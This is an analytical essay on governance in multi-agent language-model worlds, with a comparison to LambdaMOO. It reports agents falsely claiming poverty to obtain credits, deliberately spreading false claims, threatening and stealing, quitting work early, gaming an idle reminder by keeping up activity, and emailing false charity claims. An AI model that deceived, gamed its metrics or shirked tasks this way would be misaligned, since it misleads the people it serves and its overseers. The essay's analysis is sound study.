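On their first day, agents in the Claude world passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction, trust scores, a market for credits, and a requirement that public research claims be testable. The paper calls these proposals spontaneous, but Flora, which proposed the tax, had instructions in its role description to push for taxes and aim for "an economy where doing nothing is expensive". Agents in the other worlds had the same roles, so differences between the models may still explain why this society passed so many laws and others passed none.

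The approval rate of 98 per cent probably exaggerates how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, so up to three agents had no chance to object. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that most proposals passed this way. Still, only about seven of the 332 votes were against a proposal, and every agent's prompt included an instruction not to "simply vote 'for' everything".

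Akkil and colleagues point out that counting new articles does not show whether agents obeyed them. To find out whether the inaction tax worked, the researchers would have to check whether credits moved from idle agents to others after the vote. A society can keep passing laws without becoming more orderly. In the Gemini world, agents added 12 articles while offences rose at a nearly constant rate until the end.

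No agent in the Claude world committed a recorded crime, but the researchers confirmed more lies there than in any other world. A language model searched the logs for deception and flagged 29 actions. In 18 of them, agents claimed to have no credits and asked others for one, while the ledger showed that they had some. Agents need credits to recharge the energy that keeps them alive, on terms the operator sets. The number overstates how often this happened, because the same plea to five agents counts as five actions. All 29 flagged actions came from about six episodes.

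The other 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the population would respond. According to the paper, the world's articles on falsifiability, a law meant to make public claims testable, rewarded agents for doing this.

None of the flagged actions in the Claude world took place in the first nine days, so an observer who stopped watching after a week would have found no deception there. The paper nevertheless argues that a society's overall outcome is essentially fixed within the first week.

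### Claude agents among other models

The mixed world had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's count. The Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, took more than 8,000 actions between them, and Kade committed their only three offences. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

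The company's website describes this as Claude agents adopting coercive tactics, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence for learning is weak, because one agent committed all three acts, each against the agent that had burned its home. It could equally have been trying to punish that agent for the arson, since enforcement and theft can look alike in the logs, as they did in *TerraLingua*.

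Kade committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude world, but that record is also too short to show much by itself. At its mixed-world rate of offending, Kade would have had about a 26 per cent chance of committing none in that many actions. The clean records of the other nine Claude agents make it more likely that Kade's surroundings mattered. To separate provocation from imitation, the researchers could put Kade among agents that commit crimes against others but leave Kade alone.

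Grok agents changed more than Claude agents did. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. The paper attributes the drop to a peaceful majority, but elsewhere it describes the same world as having a "high-violation majority". Most agents in the mixed world committed few offences, and two committed many.

Retaliation may explain the drop. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back within the same minute, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. Only three agents in the mixed world ran on Grok, so a punch was less likely to land on an agent that would hit back.

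The paper suggests that offences in the mixed world levelled off because the behaviour had faded on its own or because the agents had developed some restraint. Emergence AI's website gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents died.

The website also reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, after governance and its relationships had broken down. This can't have happened in the Claude or Gemini runs in the table, since no agents died in either. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A model generated this explanation of its own action, so it is not reliable evidence of why Mira voted that way.

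When a vote to remove an agent passes, the administrator deletes the agent from the world, so the residents don't have to cooperate to shun it or drive it out. If the administrator didn't enforce a tax law, somebody would have to collect from every idle agent.

### Why clauses accumulate

Andy Hall, a political scientist, had agents write a constitution to guide their work on policy recommendations. Kozobarich reports that the constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and became increasingly "illegible" and "unwieldy". The agents had incentives to make substantive policy, but spent more time debating how to make it. They kept adding process after warning each other about getting bogged down in it.

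Kozobarich sees the same pattern in the AI Village, where agents took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a plan for a worldwide logistics platform. A hunt needs locations, a list of locations seems to need data about each one, and the data seem to need a dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before, but nobody asked whether the result was still a scavenger hunt. Constitutions can grow the same way when a vague clause leads to a definition and the definition needs a procedure for disputes.

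A voting rule can add to this even if it treats additions and repeals alike. Suppose ten agents need seven votes to pass a clause and seven to repeal it. Seven agents support a new clause, so it passes. If three of them later change their minds, the clause no longer has enough support to pass, but its six opponents are still one vote short of repealing it. A repeal also fails if four agents don't bother to vote.

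A simple model shows how much repeal matters. If agents add *a* clauses a day, and each existing clause has a chance *r* of repeal per day, the expected number of added clauses after *t* days is

N(t) = (a / r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

If agents add articles at a rate of *a* per day and each article has a daily chance *r* of being repealed, the number in force levels off at *a/r*. Agents in the Claude world added about two articles a day. At that rate, with a 5 per cent daily chance of repeal for each article, the number would approach 40. Without repeals, they would have 200 new articles after 100 days. After 15 days the gap between the two cases is much smaller, about 21 articles against 30, so a short experiment can easily miss the levelling off.

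Agents may also never think to repeal a rule. spacebrr, a small software project whose agents edit their own shared instructions, reports that every edit over one month added a restriction and none removed one. The report attributes this to agents shortening their instructions to save space, which removes statements of ambition but leaves constraints in place. That is plausible, because deleting a prohibition risks the harm it was meant to prevent, whereas deleting an aspiration seems harmless. The report covers only one project and comes from the people who run it.

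### What keeps a rule in force

Akkil and colleagues argue for moving important rules from prompts into code. A model under pressure may disregard an instruction, but a program that checks each action before executing it will block a forbidden one whatever the model's reasoning. Their experiment does not test this, since theft, punching and arson were possible in every world. A test would need to compare otherwise identical worlds with and without a program that blocks one of these actions.

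Code also can't block every kind of misconduct. Agents made the false claims of poverty in ordinary speech. To block them, the program would have to compare each statement with the ledger, and it could check only claims about things the ledger records, not threats or misleading hints.

Agents can write rules that later become code. A developer who publishes as kody-w (2026) describes 99 language-model agents that held more than 200 discussions about a constitution. While drafting it, they lowered the quorum from 25 to 20 per cent because not all of them were active at the same time. Another program extracted the clauses they had ratified, and a coding agent translated them into Python. Software can apply such rules without anyone having to remember them, but it will also apply a mistranslated clause. The developer reviewed the code and merged it, so a person still decided what took effect.

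Where code can't enforce a rule, other agents have to notice violations and respond to them. The experiments with pointless taboos suggested that agents need practice at this, and they also need accurate records. An agent in the Gemini world filed a complaint saying that another agent, Spark, had never tried to steal. The action log shows that Spark had tried, so a society that acted on the complaint would have protected a thief.

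Knowing who wrote a rule helps agents decide whether they may change it. After restrictions began piling up, spacebrr labelled each part of the instructions as written by the founder or by an agent. A new agent can then treat the founder's rules as fixed and question those that earlier agents added. Without the labels, a cautious agent might obey every old clause as if the founder had written it. The project also required an explicit decision to change the most influential passages, which makes them harder to change by accident.

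Expiry dates would reverse the bias against repeal. If every clause lapsed after ten days unless seven of ten agents renewed it, a clause with only four supporters would disappear. But useful rules would also disappear when agents stopped voting. The GPT-5-mini agents, who never voted, would have lost their whole constitution if they had lived past the tenth day. An expiry rule that covered only the clauses agents had added would avoid this, and it would work best if those clauses were labeled.

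For a rule to outlast its makers, newcomers also have to learn it. Prompts in Emergence World refer agents to the constitution at the town hall for more information, so a newcomer might never see an article unless it went there. The mixed world's survivors seem to have anticipated this. While they waited for Lux, they passed a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's founding history, and two of them published a letter to the new arrival.

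None of the five worlds gained a new agent, however, so no agent lived under laws made entirely by earlier residents. To test whether such laws can last, an experimenter could replace the residents one at a time and record whether the newcomers read the articles, obey them and act against agents that break them.

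## Who decides what the world rewards

Residents of Emergence World could rewrite their constitution by vote, but Emergence AI had decided that they would need credits to survive. A law about credits mattered to them only because of that need.

In such a world, a reward is anything that makes agents more likely to repeat an action, or later agents more likely to adopt it. Food works slowly as a reward, because an agent that finds enough of it lives longer and may have offspring. A prompt can work immediately, because a language model tends to do what its instructions encourage. Unlike a reward in reinforcement learning, neither changes the model's weights.

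### Who holds which lever

The table lists the main ways to change what pays in a world, with examples mostly from *TerraLingua* and Emergence World.

| Lever | What the operator can do | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Decide how much food appears, where, and how fast it spoils | Eat it, give energy away or take it from others |
| Action costs | Set the energy that moving, reproducing or writing uses up | Compensate one another from their own energy |
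| Prompts | Write the standing instructions and the descriptions of actions | Add text through messages and notes |
| Visibility | Set how far agents can see, and hide any kind of object | Carry notes away, hand them on or leave them on busy squares |
| Deletion | Remove any object or agent | Destroy notes within reach, or vote to remove a resident |
| Admission | Add agents, or let outsiders add them | Reproduce, where the code allows it |
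| Resets | Restart the world or restore an earlier state | Nothing |

Agents have these powers only because the operator's code includes them. If an operator removed the action "give" from *TerraLingua*, agents could no longer give energy from that turn on. Operators can also share some control with outsiders. In Cognizant's public world, people who add an agent write its motivational prompt.

An operator that wants agents to write fewer notes can deduct energy for each one, hide finished notes, or remove the prompt's encouragement to write them. *TerraLingua* tested all three in separate conditions, and the resulting societies differed.

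### Rewards that agents create

Agents can offer rewards of their own. One agent in *TerraLingua* announced an artifact called "contribution_reward", promising 5 energy to any being that contributed a new food location. Five energy keeps an agent alive for about five turns. In one published list of food locations, each item was worth 10 energy, so an agent would gain more by eating an item within reach than by reporting it. The offer made sense mainly for agents that had found more food than they could eat or had seen food too far away to reach.

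Nothing in the world's code enforced the promise. The agent could have taken the information and kept its energy, and the published message doesn't show that anyone collected the bounty. The reward also depended on a particular agent being alive and having enough energy. The artifact could have outlasted its author, and a newcomer might then have shared a food location and received nothing. If the operator had written the same bounty into the code, the program would have delivered it for as long as the world ran.

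Agents create penalties in the same way. In the runs with plentiful food, one agent announced that it had taken 20 energy from another and was "continuing to assert dominance in the area".

Najarro and colleagues suggest that the pressure that determines what spreads in a collective can come from markets, users or other agents instead of a goal fixed in advance. The operator still keeps some control. Suppose agents on a forum vote on one another's posts. The operator decides what those votes do, such as whether popular posts appear first and how many of them fit into a reader's prompt. The operator also controls who can join. Without a limit on admission, a person who adds a thousand agents with the same instructions has close to a thousand votes.

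### How TerraLingua's societies responded

The table compares the main condition with four others. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Condition | What changed | Turns until extinction or the end of the run | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | – | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Creative | The prompt urged creativity and innovation | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation | The prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
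| Long memory | Agents saw their last 20 turns | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Food was plentiful and evenly spread, and agents saw their last 20 turns | 419 | 3.70 |

Encouraging agents to be creative nearly doubled each agent's output, but it also caused their societies to die out in little more than one maximum lifespan. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the agents neglecting foraging and reproduction. The model that labelled their behaviour recorded 4.22 instances of artifact creation per agent, but only 0.25 of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction.

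The length of the runs suggests that the lack of offspring mattered most. An agent starts with 50 energy and would starve by about turn 50 if it never ate, so some agents in these runs must have eaten enough to live much longer. But agents reproduced an average of 0.018 times each, or about once for every 56 agents, and each run began with only 20. When the founders reached the end of their 100 turns, they had almost no descendants to replace them.

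The prompt also led agents to make more artifacts, but not more original ones. About 0.4 per cent scored above 3 out of 5 for novelty, the same share as in the main condition. The texts were somewhat more complex, at 0.73 against 0.68 on a combined measure of vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability. The societies' total output was small because they were so short-lived. Twenty agents with 9.62 artifacts each would leave fewer than 200, whereas a single run can produce thousands.

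Without motivation in the prompt, societies lasted nearly as long as in the main condition but made 56 per cent fewer artifacts per agent. With five runs, the difference in survival is too small to mean much. The paper concludes that too much outside motivation destabilises a society and too little suppresses creativity. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers tried only one creative prompt. A prompt that encouraged creativity and also reminded agents to eat and reproduce might have avoided both problems.

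The abundance condition is harder to interpret because it changed the amount of food, its distribution and the length of the agents' history all at once. Its societies collapsed four times sooner than those in the main condition, and the model detected more aggression and dominance in them than in any other condition. The paper's explanation is that plentiful food relieved the pressure to survive and led agents to defend territory. Longer histories could also have contributed, since an agent can retaliate for a theft from 15 turns ago if the theft is still in its prompt.

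The long-memory condition is a fairer comparison. Its agents had the same long history, but their food was scarce and clustered. Societies with abundant food lasted 45 per cent less time than societies in that condition. Extra food therefore did not help, but the two conditions differed in both the amount of food and its distribution. A condition with plentiful food and the usual short history would have shown more.

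The paper also reports that agents in the abundance condition rarely built on earlier work. Its evidence is that their deepest lineages averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the main condition, but the abundance runs were only a quarter as long. Their deepest lineages gained a link about every four turns, compared with every nine or ten in the main condition, so agents extended earlier texts at least as readily while their societies lasted.

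In another condition, each artifact took 10 energy to make. At that rate, the 5.31 artifacts that an average agent made in the main condition would have used 53 energy, more than a founder has at birth. According to the paper, populations in this condition soon died out. The share of artifacts that scored above 3 for novelty rose to 1.76 per cent, which could mean that agents stopped using energy on routine greetings. But novelty is relative to earlier artifacts, so a world with few artifacts will also have a larger share of novel ones.

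Agents in this condition formed only four communities on average, and 5.3 per cent of them belonged to more than one, which the paper interprets as a sign that the charge encouraged collaboration across groups. But a small, short-lived population would also have few communities. The charge both made writing less attractive and left the agents who wrote with less energy. To separate these effects, an experimenter could charge 10 energy for each artifact and divide the total equally among all agents.

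### A temporary payment with a permanent effect

An operator can permanently change a world by changing a reward for a short time. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and choose between two note formats, A and B. Two agents that both choose A receive 3 units each, two that both choose B receive 4 each, and two that choose different formats receive nothing. Everyone uses A. They would all do better if everyone used B, but an agent that switches alone meets only A users and receives nothing.

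If the operator raised the payoff for matching on B from 4 to 100, an agent would still have no reason to switch alone. The higher payoff lowers the share of agents that must switch together from 3/7 (about 43 per cent) to 3/103 (about 3 per cent), but this helps only if a group that large switches at once.

A payment for choosing B, whatever the partner does, works without a group. If a share *p* of the population uses B and the payment is *s*, an agent does better with B when

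4p + s > 3(1 − p), or s > 3 − 7p

At the start, *p* is zero and the payment has to exceed 3. Every agent that switches makes B more useful to the others, so the payment needed falls, reaching zero when 3/7 of the agents have switched.

| Share using B | Expected payoff from A | Expected payoff from B, unpaid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | More than 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 | More than 1.6 |
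| 40% | 1.8 | 1.6 | More than 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | None |

Suppose the world has 100 agents, ten A users reconsider their choice each turn, and the operator pays every B user 3.5 units per turn. After five turns, half the agents use B and the operator has paid out 525 units. The operator can then stop paying, because B is now the better choice even without the payment and the remaining agents will switch as they reconsider. If the operator stops a turn earlier, when only 40 per cent of agents use B, A is still slightly better, so the agents gradually return to A and the 350 units spent have no lasting effect.

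The agents also lose from the change at first, because many meetings end in a mismatch while both formats are in use. Not counting the payments, the agents together receive about 600 units less over the ten turns of the switch than they would have with A. After that they gain 100 units per turn, which makes up the loss in about six turns. An agent that dies during the switch bears part of the loss without receiving any of the later gain.

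Once the payments end, the world's rules are the same as before, but its agents use a different format. Somebody who examined only the current rules could not tell why. To bring the agents back to A, an operator would have to pay them more than 4 units each time they chose it.

In principle, agents could fund such a payment themselves. But the first ten to switch would need a total of more than 30 units per turn, which is a lot when founders start with 50, and every agent would prefer to let others contribute. Operators don't face this problem because they can create energy from nothing.

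Language-model agents might not follow this calculation. For example, they could switch as soon as the payment appears in their prompts, even if it is too small.

### A planner that learns as the agents adapt

In the example with two formats, the operator knows the payoffs and can work out the right payment. In a more complex world, the operator would have to try a rule, watch how the agents responded and adjust it, while the agents were also adjusting to the rule.

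In *The AI Economist*, Parkes, Socher and colleagues (2020) trained a program called a planner to set taxes for simulated workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two levels of the system. The workers learn to maximise their own utility after tax, and the planner learns to set the taxes that maximise a measure of social welfare. Neural networks control both.

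A worker's utility rises with income after tax, though by less and less, and falls in proportion to labour. A standard formula with these properties is

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is income after tax, L is labour, and η sets how quickly extra income loses its value. With η at 0.5, a worker with 1 coin gains 2 units of utility from 3 more coins. A worker with 100 coins would need 21 more for the same gain. Moving coins from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, but a tax that does so also gives workers less reason to earn them.

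*Large Legislative Models* (2024), a later paper on AI policymaking in economic simulations, describes how the planner acts and is rewarded. The planner can act only at the start of each tax period, when it either picks a rate from a fixed list for each income bracket or leaves that bracket's rate unchanged. Its reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. If early and late rewards count equally, these changes add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare, so the planner gains nothing from an improvement that disappears before the end.

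Training the planner and the workers together is unstable. When the planner raises a tax rate, workers change how much they work, and the tax that suited their old behaviour no longer suits the new one. Meanwhile, the workers are learning under rules that keep changing. To deal with this, the researchers first trained the workers under random taxes, then trained the planner alongside them so that the two could adapt to each other.

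Economists can calculate the best tax for simple economies that last a single step, and *The AI Economist* (2021), a second paper on the system, reports that the planner found it. No such answer is available for more complex economies, but the 2020 paper reports that the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity in them by 16 per cent over the alternatives tested, including a prominent formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner set a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes.

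The workers learned to game the taxes, but the planner's policies still performed well. Suppose income up to 10 coins per period is tax-free and the rate above that is 50 per cent. A worker that earns 20 coins in one period and nothing in the next pays 5 in tax. If it keeps half its goods to sell in the next period, it pays nothing.

The researchers also tested one of the planner's tax policies on people recruited online. There, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez formula, though it scored higher on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The 16 per cent advantage therefore seems to have depended on the simulated workers.

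According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any claim that the planner's taxes are better depends on which measure of welfare the researchers choose, and assumes that agents can respond only through the actions in the model. Suppose one tax leaves two workers with 10 coins each and another leaves them with 5 and 25. The second produces more total income, but the first leaves the poorer worker better off. A person has to choose which measure to use, and the planner can then find taxes that score well on it.

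The assumption about missing responses is a bigger problem in worlds of language-model agents. The agents could lend energy to a friend before the tax is due, persuade others not to pay, or leave a note on how to avoid it. The note could still influence newcomers after the planner has changed the tax. Training in stages also wouldn't transfer directly, because these agents' weights stay fixed.

### LambdaMOO's administrators withdraw and return

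The planner never gives up its power, but the administrators of LambdaMOO tried to give up theirs. LambdaMOO was a text world for people, run on a computer at a Xerox research centre in California. Players typed commands to move, talk and build rooms and objects out of code. A few administrators, known as wizards, could change anything.

On 9 December 1992, the founder, Pavel Curtis, announced that the wizards would stop settling disputes and act only as technicians. They had grown tired of policing quarrels, according to *help manners*, as reported by Stivale (1997). Curtis later said that hassles and unfriendliness became more annoying after the change. In March 1993, a player used a program to send sexually explicit and violent text to other players' screens. Many players demanded action at a public meeting, but they had no procedure for judging or punishing anyone. One wizard, acting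 alone, then permanently excluded the player's character.

Curtis then created a system of petitions and ballots, again by his own decision. As *The Government of LambdaMoo* describes it, wizards first vetted a petition, checking among other things that it was technically feasible, safe for the system and unlikely to conflict with real-world law. The petition then needed signatures equal to 5 per cent of the average number of votes on all ballots. If it got them, the community had two weeks to vote, and the proposal passed only with at least two votes in favour for every vote against.

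The two-to-one margin made it hard to either add or remove formal law. Jennifer Mnookin's study of the world's legal system, a chapter in Ludlow's collection *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, describes a split between players who wanted more formal law and players who thought it was spoiling a game. Several proposals for more law, including one for a judicial review board, won a majority but fell short of two to one. Proposals from the opponents of law did worse. One would have let players opt out of arbitration and hit offenders with virtual plastic bats, with a 24-hour ban for anyone hit often enough. It lost by 345 votes to 376, and would have needed 752 in favour to pass against that many opposing votes.

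Wizards found it difficult to be only technicians when they vetted petitions. Some players petitioned to settle disputes by a game of Scrabble. The wizards rejected the petition because two players could have invented a dispute and agreed that the winner would receive a larger quota, the allowance that limited how much a player could build. The objection was sound, but rejecting the petition was also a social decision because it protected the existing way of distributing a scarce resource.

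Mnookin, whose account covers events up to early 1996, thought the legal system would probably last as long as LambdaMOO did. On 16 May 1996, the wizards took back their authority. In a statement partly reproduced in a forum post titled *Shutdown-petition*, they wrote that the line between technical and social matters "is not a clear one, and never can be", and that players harassed them each time they failed to respect it. They acknowledged that they had made social decisions all along and said they would feel free to do so from then on.

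The wizards left players one new power. Any eligible voter could start a petition, with fixed wording, to shut down LambdaMOO. If it reached a ballot and at least as many players voted for closure as against it, the wizards would close the world after eight weeks, even though changing one of its rules had required a two-to-one majority. But a vote against closure would not have shown that players accepted being ruled by the wizards, because a player who resented them but had friends and years of building work in LambdaMOO would have voted to keep it open.

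The players had three and a half years to make their system of government permanent, with signatures, mediators and hundreds of voters. It still depended on the wizards' willingness to carry out its decisions, because no one else could. Language-model agents that vote under an operator's software, no matter how many laws they pass, depend on the operator in the same way.

### Goals and nudges in the AI Village

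The staff of the AI Village constantly use lighter methods than those of LambdaMOO's wizards. Kozobarich reports that they usually give the agents a goal for one to three weeks, such as opening a merchandise store or reducing global poverty. Every few weeks, the agents can choose their own goals. One agent held philosophical conversations with people, and another built a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The staff still decide when these free periods begin and end.

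A goal doesn't specify how much work is enough. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent struggled through short, broken sessions, repeatedly promised to make progress, and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually introduced an automatic reminder for idle agents, and this agent needed several before it went back to work.

Inactivity triggers the reminder, so an agent can stop it by doing almost anything. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, "My architecture rewards activity", and said the easiest thing to do was to keep posting. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but the operator's reminders also encourage activity, whether or not the account is right.

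Agents also replace a goal they cannot easily measure with one they can. During a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, and put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. The operator's rules contributed to this by barring agents from contacting strangers unprompted, which made reaching donors harder than checking links.

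*TerraLingua* avoids one form of this problem because the model that scores its agents reads their logs only after the run, so the agents can't adjust their behaviour to its scores. The Village's agents have real tasks and know what the staff want. This makes their work more useful, but they may also start to aim for any measure of success they can see.

The staff have more power through their control of the software than through their corrections. The agents could let their vote against Claude Code stand after an administrator corrected them, because the correction was only text. If the staff had wanted to reverse the vote, they could have put Claude Code back into the game without anyone's agreement.

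### Operators, residents and outsiders

After the abuse in LambdaMOO, players disagreed about who should be in charge. Koster's *On Trust, Part III* lists four camps that the journalist Julian Dibbell described. Legalists wanted written laws, royalists wanted the wizards (the administrators) back in charge, technolibertarians wanted tools that let players protect themselves, and anarchists wanted the community to exclude offenders without formal government. Anyone who runs a world of agents faces similar choices.

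The royalists' position has a practical basis. Somebody must be able to stop a harmful process quickly, and the operator is the only party that can always do so. The operator can also change a reward that agents are stuck with, as with the two note formats. The main objection is that operators can be wrong, and agents have no way to appeal. *TerraLingua*'s creative prompt came from researchers who wanted a flourishing culture, but the agents given it left almost no offspring. Operators may also want something other than the residents' good, such as publicity or a dramatic result.

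Self-government draws on what residents know. They are the first to find out that a register is out of date or that a tax is easy to avoid, and they can try solutions the operator has not thought of. But they can also judge one another unfairly. Stivale describes a 1994 case in which LambdaMOO suspended a player called SamIAm for six months on charges that stayed secret. A stand-in brought the case for anonymous accusers, one of whom had also contacted the administrator of the computer system SamIAm used, which forced him offline before he could defend himself. Stivale's account is not neutral, since he was on friendly terms with SamIAm, and a wizard later denied that the proceedings were secret. In societies of language-model agents, a majority may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because agents on one model can share the same error.

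Players can limit an operator's power without taking control of the world. The founder of MediaMOO, a related world for media researchers, alone decided whom to admit until some players called her refusals arbitrary. In October 1993 the players set up a council whose members each represented at least 15 players. It advised her on admissions, but nobody had clearly defined its wider role. Stivale reports that this vagueness caused conflict and contributed to the council's end.

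Outside oversight can protect people whom neither the operator nor the residents represent. Mnookin considers how courts might have treated LambdaMOO. If they had seen it as a social club, its members could have gone to court whatever the club's own rules said. If they had seen it as a village, members would have had to try local remedies first. If they had seen it as a separate country, it would have had jurisdiction over its own disputes. If they had seen it as a role-playing game, harm between characters would have been settled within the game, but a real person harmed outside it could have sued whoever controlled the character.

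The comparison with a game suits worlds of language-model agents best, because it separates what happens to the agents from what happens to people. Stealing energy in *TerraLingua* harms no one outside that world, but when agents in the AI Village send emails with false claims about a charity, they harm people in the real world. Those agents can't pay damages, so the people who run or deploy them would have to be held responsible.

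The main objection to outside oversight is that outsiders depend on the operator for access and often don't know the world well enough to judge it. Kozobarich could report the Village's failures, but she had no power to change anything. An inspector with that power could still miss the decisive event, such as a subsidy that ended long ago, if it left no trace in the current rules. Inspectors would need a dated record of every change the operator made to prompts, costs, visibility and membership, including those it later reversed.
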